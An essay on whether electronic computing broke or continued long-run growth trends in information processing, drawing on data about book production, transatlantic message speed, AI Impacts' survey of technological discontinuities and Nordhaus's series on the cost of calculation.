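# Computing and the growth of information processing: a break or a continuation

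## What is being measured, and what would count as a break

Information processing means storing information, sending it, and transforming it by calculation or reasoning, whether people or machines do the work. Long before electronics, people kept accounts on clay tablets, sent letters and worked out sums on counting boards. Printing, the telegraph and the mechanical calculator each made some part of the work faster or cheaper. Electronic computers took over much of the calculating from the 1940s onward, and artificial intelligence (AI) has since extended the work machines do to include writing, programming and mathematical proof. Some observers think the computer broke the earlier pattern of growth, while others see it as one more tool in an expansion that was already under way. Much of the disagreement arises because people count different things and use the word "break" for growth curves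 of quite different shapes.

### What can be counted

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) inventories 60 kinds of technology between 1986 and 2007 and sorts them into storage, communication and computation. Storage carries information through time and is measured in bits. Communication carries information through space and is measured in bits per second. Computation transforms information according to a set of instructions and is usually measured in operations per second, often in millions. The borders between these categories are a little arbitrary. A book in the post is both stored and communicated information, but Hilbert and López count books as storage, mainly because nobody keeps statistics on how many are sent.

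The word "bit" has two meanings, and the difference matters when measuring information over a long period. On a hard disk, a bit is a place that can hold a 0 or a 1. In the mathematical theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, a bit is the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. If two frames of a film are identical, the second takes up as much space on an uncompressed disk as the first, but it carries no information in Shannon's sense because the receiver could have predicted it. Compression software removes that kind of repetition. In the second part of their article, Hilbert and López estimate that a megabyte of disk filled with uncompressed video in 1986 held a sixtieth as much information as the same megabyte did with the best compression of 2007, a gain that counting hardware alone would miss.

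Computation has no such correction. Operations per second measure how many steps a machine takes, not what those steps achieve, so a better algorithm that does the same job in half the steps leaves the figure unchanged. Hilbert and López wanted to adjust for this, but the statistics they needed, on which algorithms the world's computers run and how often, do not exist.

Even a perfect count of capacity doesn't measure how much of it people use. Hilbert and López imagine four internet users whose subscriptions add up to 10 megabits per second. That total falls to 0.5 when weighted by the hours the users report spending online, and to 0.3 when measured by actual traffic. The real gap for general-purpose computers was nearly as wide, with between 6% and 9% of installed capacity in use.

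The amount of distinct information is smaller still. An earlier inventory at Berkeley estimated that the world produced 2 to 3 exabytes of new information in 1999 (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes). Hilbert and López estimated that in 2000 the world could store 54 exabytes and communicated 1,150 exabytes. More than nine-tenths of that communication was television, which sends the same programme to millions of sets.

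A count of bits doesn't measure useful knowledge. A minute of television contains roughly as many bits as 12 million written words, but nobody learns as much from it as from reading that many words. A spoken word contains as many bits as about 750 written ones, since the sound also conveys the speaker's voice, pitch and pace. If a society switched from letters to video calls and had exactly the same conversations, its count of bits would rise enormously. Hilbert and López say that they measure the quantity of information, and that its value needs a separate measure.

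### Doubling times and charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time is constant. A quantity that grows 7.2% a year doubles every 10 years, and one that grows 41% doubles every 2.

On an ordinary chart, every exponential curve looks like a break. The line seems flat for most of its length and then shoots up at the right-hand edge, whichever year the chart ends in, because the latest doubling always adds more than all the earlier ones together. A logarithmic chart removes this illusion by giving equal vertical distances to equal multiplications, so going from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as going from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a faster rate makes the line steeper. Using such a chart, Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that world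 population from 10,000 to 3000 BCE lies close to a straight line, roughly tripling every three thousand years. Later points lie above that line.

### One series, four continuations

An invented series starts at 1 unit and doubles every 10 years, reaching 32 in year 50. The table shows its later values if the doubling continues at that rate, and under four alternatives.

| What happens in year 50 | Year 52 | Year 60 | Year 70 | Year 80 |
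|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: doubling every 10 years | 37 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Jump by a factor of 8, then the old rate | 294 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Trend break: doubling every 2 years | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Each doubling takes a fifth less time than the last | 38 | 79 | 278 | 2,405 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,024 | 37 | 62 | 117 | 210 |

A jump is a sudden rise in level, measured in years of progress at the old rate. If a measure that has doubled every 10 years suddenly rises by a factor of 8, that is three doublings, so the jump is 30 years. This convention comes from *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden advances. In its worked example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the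 old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred or more large. The size of a jump depends heavily on the earlier growth rate. If the measure had already been doubling every 2 years, the same factor of 8 would be a jump of only 6 years, too small to count as substantial.

A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate at an identifiable date. Only the switch to two-year doubling meets that definition. The jump permanently changes the level but not the growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, the jump appears as a step between two parallel lines, and the trend break appears as a kink. Whether to call a jump a "break" is partly a matter of taste, but by year 80 the series with the kink is more than 500 times higher than the series with the step.

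Steadily shrinking doubling times produce superexponential growth, a line that curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. The acceleration has a start date, but that date does not separate an old rate from a new one, so there is no trend break. In the table, the doublings after year 50 take 8 years, then 6.4, then 5.12, and so on. Those times add up to exactly 40 years, so the series passes every finite number before year 90, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general condition. If a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to the power r, then r = 1 gives exponential growth, and any r above 1 gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Superexponential growth need not end that way. If A grows at a rate proportional to A times its own logarithm, it outgrows every exponential but remains finite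 at every date. Doubling times of 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2½ years (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and onward) behave in much the same way, shrinking towards zero while their sum grows without limit.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The singularity marks a date before which something that the model leaves out must take over. (The *technological* singularity, a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow, is a different idea with a borrowed name.) The best-known case is world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, explains that the exact date was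 a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. *Time* reported that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population. Even so, using data up to 2023, Yakovenko finds that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 describes population well from 1700 to 2000. The points fall away from the curve only after that, so three centuries of good fit did not indicate that growth was about to slow.

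An S-curve, or logistic curve, grows almost exponentially while it is small, slows after its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation multiplies the exponential growth rate by (1 − y/L), where y is the current level and L is the ceiling. When y is 1% of L, that factor is 0.99, and the difference from exponential growth is too small to notice. The same equation describes the whole curve, so the levelling-off is not a trend break.

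### Why the early readings settle so little

In year 52, three of the table's five rows read 37, 37 and 38, so a measurement error of a few per cent would hide whether a series is about to enter runaway growth, level off or continue at the same rate. The other two, the jump and the trend break, are visible immediately but easy to confuse. A reading of 1,024 in year 60 fits doubling every 2 years and a single 16-fold jump followed by growth at the old rate equally well. AI Impacts therefore recognises a faster mode of growth only after two surprising points in a row.

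S-curves are the worst case. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data reveal the growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling or the midpoint. It constructs curves that are purely exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so that even unlimited, error-free data from below that level could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Fitting software still returns an answer, but a biased one. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the true midpoint arrived. The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts have each put the peak in the near future. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the same tendency for fitted curves to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure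 allows.

Recent AI data have produced a dispute of this kind. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times software engineers on a set of tasks to measure each task's length, then reports the length at which each AI system succeeds in half its attempts. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the same figures in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. They granted that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve, but supported theirs with a theory that training in step-by-step reasoning had set off a second burst of growth just as the first was fading.

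The bias would produce a midpoint this close to the present whether or not growth was slowing. The midpoint could also be tested, because a logistic curve never rises above twice its midpoint level, whereas eleven more months of doubling every seven months would nearly triple that level. METR extended its series to May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and accept that growth up to then was exponential. They object to the unit, because going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps are tenfold. A straight line on METR's chart therefore does not represent equal gains in ability.

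### A total that bends when its parts do not

A total can show a break in trend even when none of its parts does. Suppose people have 1,000 units of capacity, growing at a constant 1% a year, and machines have 1 unit, growing at a constant 50% a year. The growth rate of the total will rise from about 1% a year towards 50%.

In the first year the total grows by about 1%, since people supply nearly all of it. In year 10 machines supply 58 units and people 1,105, and the total is growing by 3.4% a year. Machines overtake people after about 17.5 years, when the total is growing by 25% a year. By year 25 its growth rate is 48%, and it then slowly approaches 50%. On a logarithmic chart, people and machines each follow a straight line, and the total stays close to the higher one, so it bends upward where the lines cross. Anyone who had records of only the total would look for an invention around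 year 17 and find none. The break that some observers see in the speed of calculation in 1944 may also be a point where one steady trend overtook another.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this arithmetic to research. AI research labour is growing several hundred times faster than human research labour, so total research labour should grow much faster once AI makes up a large part of it. The result might be a century of technological progress in a few years.

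Adding the two capacities assumes that a unit of machine capacity can fully substitute for a unit of human capacity, which is a strong assumption. If every piece of work instead needs one unit of each, output is limited by whichever is scarcer. It grows by 50% a year until year 17.5 and by 1% a year after that, so the same two straight lines now produce a downward trend break.

### The rate of growth and the role of the machine

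So what machines do for people can affect how fast the total grows. It remains a separate question. A machine serves as an extension when the person remains a necessary part of the work and gains capacity from it, and as a replacement when adding a person no longer improves the result. (Philosophers who hold that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind have extension in view.)

A break in growth and a change in the machine's role can happen separately. Suppose an office's calculating machines have doubled in speed every 10 years and begin to double every 2. Growth has broken from its trend, but the machines' role is the same, because a clerk still has to choose the figures and enter them. Now suppose a translation program improves at a steady pace for decades. For most of that time a human translator makes its drafts better, but one year the corrections stop helping. The program has gone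 from extension to replacement with no change in its rate of improvement. Ord separates the same two questions when he defines recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. His term covers cases where people do almost all the work and cases where they do none, and in either case progress may explode or fizzle out.

Shares of computing capacity cannot settle what role people play in information processing. Hilbert and López report that general-purpose computers, the kind whose user decides what to do with them, fell from 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 to 3% in 2007, when most of the rest was in graphics chips. This fall doesn't show that people lost their role, because a graphics chip draws what the person at the screen has asked for, and the drawing has no purpose without that person. A better test is whether adding a person to the work improves the result,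 though the answer depends on where the work begins and ends. For example, a translator whose corrections no longer help may still be the one who knows which letters are worth translating.

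## Printing and the telegraph: how earlier information technologies changed the pace

The rarer sudden breaks were in information technology before electronics, the more explanation and evidence a claimed break in computing needs. Enough figures survive to check for such breaks in both printing and the telegraph. Historians have estimated how many books Western Europe produced in each century since the sixth, and records of ships and cables show how long a short message took to cross the Atlantic.

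### Thirteen centuries of books

The book figures come from Buringh and van Zanden's *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009). They estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample of known copies, correcting for regions and periods that the sample over- or under-represents. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed print run, which rises from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500 and 1,000 in 1800. The table rounds their totals and adds the growth from one century to the next.

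| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books | Total compared with the century before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | | |
| 7th | 11,000 | | × 0.8 |
| 8th | 44,000 | | × 4.1 |
| 9th | 202,000 | | × 4.6 |
| 10th | 136,000 | | × 0.7 |
| 11th | 212,000 | | × 1.6 |
| 12th | 769,000 | | × 3.6 |
| 13th | 1.8 million | | × 2.3 |
| 14th | 2.7 million | | × 1.6 |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million | × 6.4 |
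| 16th | very few | 217 million | × 12.4 |
| 17th | very few | 532 million | × 2.4 |
| 18th | very few | 984 million | × 1.8 |

Book production was growing long before Johannes Gutenberg invented his press around 1440. Manuscript output rose about 370-fold between the sixth century and the fifteenth, doubling roughly every 105 years, though it fell in two of those centuries. Monasteries drove the early growth, and later demand came mostly from universities and lay readers. According to History of Information, handwritten book production increased considerably in the decade before printing and during its first years, partly because paper had become cheaper.

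Book production then grew much faster. In 1550 alone, Western Europe produced some 3 million books, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that the doubling time fell from 104 years before the press to 43 years after it, which looks like a trend break.

Output grew twelvefold in the sixteenth century, but growth then slowed. In the seventeenth century output grew at a rate that would double it in about 77 years, and in the eighteenth at a rate that would double it in about 113 years, slightly slower than the average for manuscripts. If manuscripts had kept to their old trend, Europe would have reached the output of the sixteenth century about 470 years later than it did, and that of the eighteenth about 500 years later, so the lead from printing hardly grew between the two. On these figures, printing caused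 a very large jump over a century and a half, after which growth returned to roughly its old rate.

That reading depends on the assumed print runs, which Buringh and van Zanden deliberately kept low. If the average run in the eighteenth century was twice as long as they assumed, the doubling time for that century falls to 53 years and the trend break remains. Even for the first decades of printing, the number of copies is uncertain. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* cites older estimates of ten million and twenty million copies before 1501.

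AI Impacts did not count the printing press among its clear breaks. It measured a jump of 180 years in 1500, but also one of 161 years in 900, when nobody had invented anything comparable. Because the data have only one reading per century, a jump of that size may not reflect any change that people at the time would have noticed.

The size of the change also depends on which prices are compared. Our World in Data reports that in 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy, which makes printing 341 times cheaper per copy. The economic historian Gregory Clark compared craftsmen's wages with the price of a standard book in England and found a 20-fold gain in productivity over 200 years. Dutch book prices fell by about four-fifths between 1460 and 1550. English book prices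 had already dropped sharply around 1350, apparently when paper replaced parchment, so the fall after printing may have continued an earlier one. Clark found only 32 price quotations from before 1450, too few to tell whether it did.

### Did printing change what people knew?

Since 1979, when Elizabeth Eisenstein published the two-volume *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, historians have argued about whether all these copies amounted to a revolution. Late in the fifteenth century, printers began to take over the reproduction of texts from copyists. Eisenstein writes in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, a shorter book that makes the same case, that this change "revolutionized all forms of learning".

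Eisenstein's argument depends on printed copies being identical as well as on their price. Each time a scribe copies a table of planetary positions, he may add mistakes, so two astronomers in different towns can't be sure they have the same numbers. If both own copies from one print run, either can report an error and the other can find it on the same page. In a passage that A Working Library quotes, Eisenstein applies this to Copernicus. Astronomers had no revolutionary new observations until half a century after his death, but he lived from 1473 to 1543, while printing was changing which books a scholar could consult. She argues that mapmakers, chronologists and lawyers also first reproduced the achievements of the ancient Greek world and then quickly surpassed them.

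The historian Adrian Johns attacked the premise in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). As Stallybrass summarises him, early printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts, and printers often sold them in small runs to narrow groups of readers. Eisenstein's *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (2002) and Johns's *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002) set out the two positions side by side in the *American Historical Review*.

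In a review of a book by David McKitterick, Johns (2006) restated his view that printers and readers had to achieve uniformity, and that the press was only one ingredient. McKitterick documented the many kinds of variation that printing introduced. He described sixteenth- and seventeenth-century readers as anxious about the errors that presses were multiplying, and continued his history to the industrial printing of the mid-nineteenth century. Many of the effects that people credit to Gutenberg developed fully only over that long period, during which speech and handwriting continued alongside print.

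Johns admitted that the revisionists had not yet written a synthesis to rival Eisenstein's. Stallybrass defends Eisenstein's main claim, arguing that printing had an even more revolutionary effect than she first proposed.

Book counts support Eisenstein on quantity, since nothing in the manuscript record matches the sixteenth century. Nobody has a comparable series for reliability, so that dispute remains open. Both sides could be right, one about quantity and the other about reliability. Printing replaced hand copying within about two generations, because a printing shop gained almost nothing by adding copyists. People still had to check texts, correct them and decide whether to trust them, and that work may have changed much more slowly.

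### Nine days, then four hours

Until 1858 a message from New York to London went by ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the crossing at about nine days at the steamship record of about 14 knots. In August 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable began carrying messages. A 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria took sixteen and a half hours to transmit, and the cable failed after six weeks. Another cable snapped in 1865 after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it, so messages kept going by ship until a permanent connection was made in 1866.

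AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend and the second a further 1,335 years ahead, for a 140-character message. A rough calculation shows where the first figure comes from. Such a message has about 24 words and would take four hours at the rate of the Queen's message. That is 54 times faster than the nine days a ship took, or about 5.75 doublings. Ships had crossed at 5.8 knots on Columbus's second voyage in 1493 and at about 14 knots by 1858, so their speed had doubled about every 287 years. Multiplying 5.75 by 287 gives about 1,650 years, the same order of magnitude as the published figure.

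The size of the jump depends on how fast ships are assumed to improve. Steamships were improving much faster than ships had since Columbus. The *Oregon* crossed at 18.6 knots in 1884, which implies that speed doubled about every 63 years, and at that rate the cable was only about 360 years early. If speed instead grows by a fixed number of knots each year, at the average rate from 1493 to 1858, the jump is about 33,000 years. The cable was a large jump under any of these assumptions, but the estimates vary too much for the exact number of years to mean much.

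The first cable's speed advantage also depended on the length of the message. Grace estimates that in 1858 a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

People had used telegraphs on land for years before anyone could lay a cable long enough to cross the ocean. By then, the telegraph could carry a message far faster than any ship. Grace describes the same pattern with aircraft. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about the speed of an ocean liner but could cover only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when a plane could cross the Atlantic nonstop, it did so about four times faster than the best liner. Two technologies can each improve fairly smoothly and still produce a jump in the record if the faster one can't compete until it reaches a minimum range.

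Engineers also use a broader measure of telecommunications performance, the data a link carries per second multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no departure from the trend in this measure equal to more than ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015. (AI Impacts has since found errors on the page, but thinks they probably leave this conclusion intact.) Whether the telegraph broke the trend therefore depends on whether one considers short messages across one ocean or communication capacity in general.

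### A survey of sudden advances

The cables and the press are both cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020. They wanted to know how often technology advances in sudden jumps, to help judge whether AI might. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They left about fifty unfinished or unexamined. For the rest, they looked for a measurable quantity with a usable history, and ended up with 21 case studies and 37 or 38 trends (Grace gives both numbers).

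The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, usually assuming steady or exponential growth. They then subtracted the years that had passed, so a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation counts as zero. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real surprise. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if it passes this test.

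Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858
- the Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866, counted separately
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon, 1918
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931
- nuclear weapons, 1945
- the intercontinental ballistic missile, first tested in 1957
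- a ceramic superconductor that works at unusually warm temperatures, 1987

Another five events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. A further 48 events departed from the best guess by at least ten years, but their trends were too noisy or sparse for this to mean much.

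Of the fifteen robust events, only the two cables concern information, and none concerns computing. The survey did examine several information technologies.

| Measure | Period | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1492–93, 1841–1928 | Two robust (1858, 1866), one uncertain (1493) |
| Books produced in Western Europe | 600–1800 | Five, none robust |
| Price of books in England | 14th–19th century | Sharp fall, but earlier trend unclear |
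| Data rate times distance, all technologies | 1840–2015 | None |
| Total cable capacity across the Atlantic | 1956–2018 | None |
| Rating of the best chess program | 1984–2018 | None |
| Errors in an image-recognition contest | 2010–2012 | None |

The speed and price of calculation, the quantities that matter most for judging the computer, are not among the trends.

### From a search to a base rate

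Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump. Because the researchers went looking for abrupt cases, they say this figure is at best a loose upper limit on the chance that a technology picked at random has such a jump at some point in its history.

The choice of measure also affects the result. Sixteen of the trends track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the uncertain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured something closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them contained a large jump. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but they gave no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but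 only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that fits the earlier warships better.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to remove the first of these problems. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about sudden jumps when they compiled it. Relying mostly on Wikipedia's entries, he judged that 19 had seen a break, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the breaks big, or 24% of the sample. He guessed that about a third of the big breaks would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, and he rounded that to 10%.

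So correcting for selection cuts the estimate from about a third to about a tenth, but the correction has weak points. The one-third survival rate is an assumption. Sempere's judgements rest on brief reading rather than measured series, and he suspected that his interest in the subject would lead him to see too many breaks. He counted printing as a break, for instance, and thought AI Impacts' standard was too strict because it left printing out. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two studies shared eight technologies, three of which had passed the stricter test. That is close to the original 32%, but eight cases are too few to tell a third from a tenth, and AI Impacts had chosen its cases because they looked abrupt.

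A base rate is most useful when there is little direct evidence. Suppose someone thinks a given measure of computing has a 10% chance of containing a large jump, and then finds data that are 20 times more likely if there was one. The probability rises to 69%. With a starting estimate of 32%, the same data would raise it to 90%, so the choice between Sempere's and AI Impacts' base rates matters. If the data are 1,000 times more likely, both starting estimates rise to more than 99%. There are detailed records of computing speed and price, and where those are clear, they should outweigh a base rate drawn from technologies such as pyramids and bridges.

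Computing can also be measured in many ways, including speed, memory, price and energy use. If ten independent measures each had a 10% chance of a large jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 65%. Real measures of computing tend to move together, so the true figure is lower, but a person who tries enough of them will probably find a jump somewhere. Sempere raised his own 10% figure to about 30% for AI, based on what he knew about the field, and said he had no principled method for doing so.

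The survey is less informative about lasting changes in the growth rate. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at some point sped up or slowed down sharply, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump may signal faster progress to come, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the connection may come from the method, because when readings are a decade apart, a switch to faster growth can look like a jump even if the level never moved suddenly. Telling the two apart in computing requires readings much less than a decade apart, from both before and after the first electronic machines.

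## Calculating speed since 1850: a break in 1944 or a gradual acceleration

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the speed and cost of 253 devices, from a clerk with a pencil to the personal computers of 2006, and dated a sharp break in the trend to 1944. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied a different set of records and found that a smoothly accelerating curve fits them about as well as a break. Progress in ordinary processors has since slowed, which no one would have expected from either description.

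### From a clerk to a benchmark

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured computing power relative to a person calculating by hand. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1. At that speed, a million standard calculations take 278 hours.

No single task suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several tests, each suited to its period. He measured the early devices by how long they took to add. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a comparison in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, a sixfold gain. Many early machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed their users multiplied by adding repeatedly.

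The roboticist Hans Moravec devised a formula that works for early calculators and electronic computers alike:

computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The divisor is the average time per step when a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. The first bracket measures the amount of information handled in each step, which increases with memory size and with the length of a "word", the group of digits the machine processes at once.

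For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight multiplied memory by word length (minus seven) and divided the result by the time a machine spends on calculation and on input and output. He tuned the index to the performance of real machines on different jobs. For later computers, Nordhaus used benchmark programs, which time a machine on tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and simulating particle physics.

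Results from two different tests can be compared through a machine rated on both. The VAX 11/780, for example, is the reference machine for many modern benchmarks, and Nordhaus rates it at 150 million times the power of a person calculating by hand.

Small errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked the result by having a colleague run simple arithmetic on a Dell personal computer. It did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. The average step in Moravec's formula therefore took 0.35 billionths of a second, compared with 16 seconds by hand, which makes the computer 46 billion times faster per step. The formula also includes the computer's larger memory and longer words, which raise its advantage about tenfold, to 470 billion, compared with 410 billion from the chained index.

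### The break around 1944

Between 1850 and 2006, computing power increased about 2-trillion-fold. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much calculation, and an hour's wages bought 73 trillion times as much. That is 41 doublings in computing power, or one every 3.8 years on average, but they came very unevenly.

Typical machines of the late nineteenth century had 6.5 times the power of hand calculation, and those of 1900 to 1939 had 18 times. The multiple rose to 1,670 in the 1940s, 118,000 in the 1950s, and 839 billion by 2000–2006. Nordhaus puts the gain before the 1940s at about 3% a year, which was probably close to productivity growth in the economy as a whole.

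To compare decades, he fitted a line to the cost of calculation and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. He used logarithmic rates, which suit very fast growth. A logarithmic rate of 69.3% a year means doubling every year, so dividing 69.3 by the rate gives the doubling time in years, or the halving time for a falling cost. A rate of 45% equals ordinary growth of 57% a year.

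| Period | Annual fall in the cost of calculation | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The rate before 1945 is lower than the 3% that comes from comparing typical machines, and it has a standard error of one percentage point, so it barely differs from no progress at all. Either figure is tiny next to 45%. (Nordhaus's table of typical machines gives the cost of a million calculations in the 1950s as $76.40, three times the figure for the 1940s. That is a misprint, since the growth rates he prints with it imply 76 cents.)

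Nordhaus tested whether the trend changed in 1945 using a Chow test, which measures how much the fit improves when the trend is allowed to differ before and after a given year. The fit improved most with a break in 1944, though neighbouring years did nearly as well. The acceleration in 1985 is statistically just as clear as the one in 1945. He could not explain the slowdown between them.

Fast growth therefore began long before the microchip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors in a given area of chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Between 1945 and 1980 the cost of calculation fell by 37% a year, so Moore's law describes the later part of a decline that began with relays and vacuum tubes. It also understates the gains, because a computer's performance depends on more than how many transistors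 it has. From 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implies.

### How far to trust the early figures

The evidence for the years before 1945 is thin. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the early machines differ by up to a factor of three.

Even the rating of an abacus depends on who is using it. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. When the champion used it, the abacus had about 4.5 times the power of hand calculation, but the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10% faster than hand calculation.

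An error of a factor of three, spread over the 90 years from 1850 to 1940, would change the growth rate by 1.2 percentage points a year, too little to explain the difference between 3% and 45%. But it could easily hide a gradual acceleration in the 1920s and 1930s. The figures show that growth became much faster around the middle of the 20th century, though they are weaker evidence that it did so within a few years.

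Another reason to doubt the break is that Nordhaus switched from addition times to broader measures in about 1944, when the trend also changed. But he found that from 1900 to 1978 his index grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed alone, so the acceleration also appears when the measure stays the same.

The acceleration of 1985 also came while the benchmarks were changing. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, doesn't depend on any benchmark. It rose by 4% a year between typical machines of the 1970s and those of the 1980s, and by 30% a year between those of the 1980s and those of the 1990s, so this acceleration was real too. The slow growth before it may partly reflect a change in the kind of machine people were buying. The typical machine of the 1980s had only half the memory of its 1970s predecessor, presumably because the sample now included small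 personal computers.

Smaller differences between decades mean less, because the measured rate of improvement can depend on the benchmark. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one benchmark and 24% on the other, and he could not explain the difference.

The postwar rates also describe the price of calculation rather than the price of computers. Between 1969 and 2005 the price of computing power fell by 51% a year on Nordhaus's measure, while official US price indexes for computers fell by roughly 20% a year. Official indexes track components and features, and a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, but the Dell machine built around it cost $809. On the official figures, progress was still several times faster after the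 war than before it, but the contrast is much less extreme.

### Speed, price and the number of machines

The typical machine of the 1940s had 94 times the power of the typical machine of 1900 to 1939. At 3% growth a year, that gain would have taken about 150 years. The midpoints of the two periods are 25 years apart, so the machines of the 1940s were about 125 years ahead of that rate. This jump is large enough to belong with the Atlantic cables in AI Impacts' survey of sudden advances.

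The jump was smaller for price than for speed. The cost of a million calculations fell from $92 to $26 between the same two periods. At 3% a year, that fall would have taken about 42 years, only 17 more than it did. The machines of the 1940s were very fast but also very expensive. For people paying for calculation, the biggest change was the faster improvement afterwards, as the typical cost fell 34-fold between the 1940s and the 1950s. The 1940s therefore look mainly like a trend break in price, but like both a jump and a trend break in speed.

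A speed index also doesn't measure how many machines people own. Manufacturers had made a total of about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920. Nordhaus estimates that the United States had about 0.001 units of machine computing power per hour worked in 1900, about 1 unit by the middle of the century, and about a trillion by 2005.

Those estimates imply that total machine capacity per hour worked grew by about 14% a year in the first half of the century, when individual machines were improving by about 3% a year. After 1950 the total grew by about 50% a year. Its growth rate therefore rose by a factor of between three and four, while the rate at which individual machines improved rose about fifteenfold. Records of the total alone would still show an acceleration, but the boom in adding machines would make it look much less abrupt.

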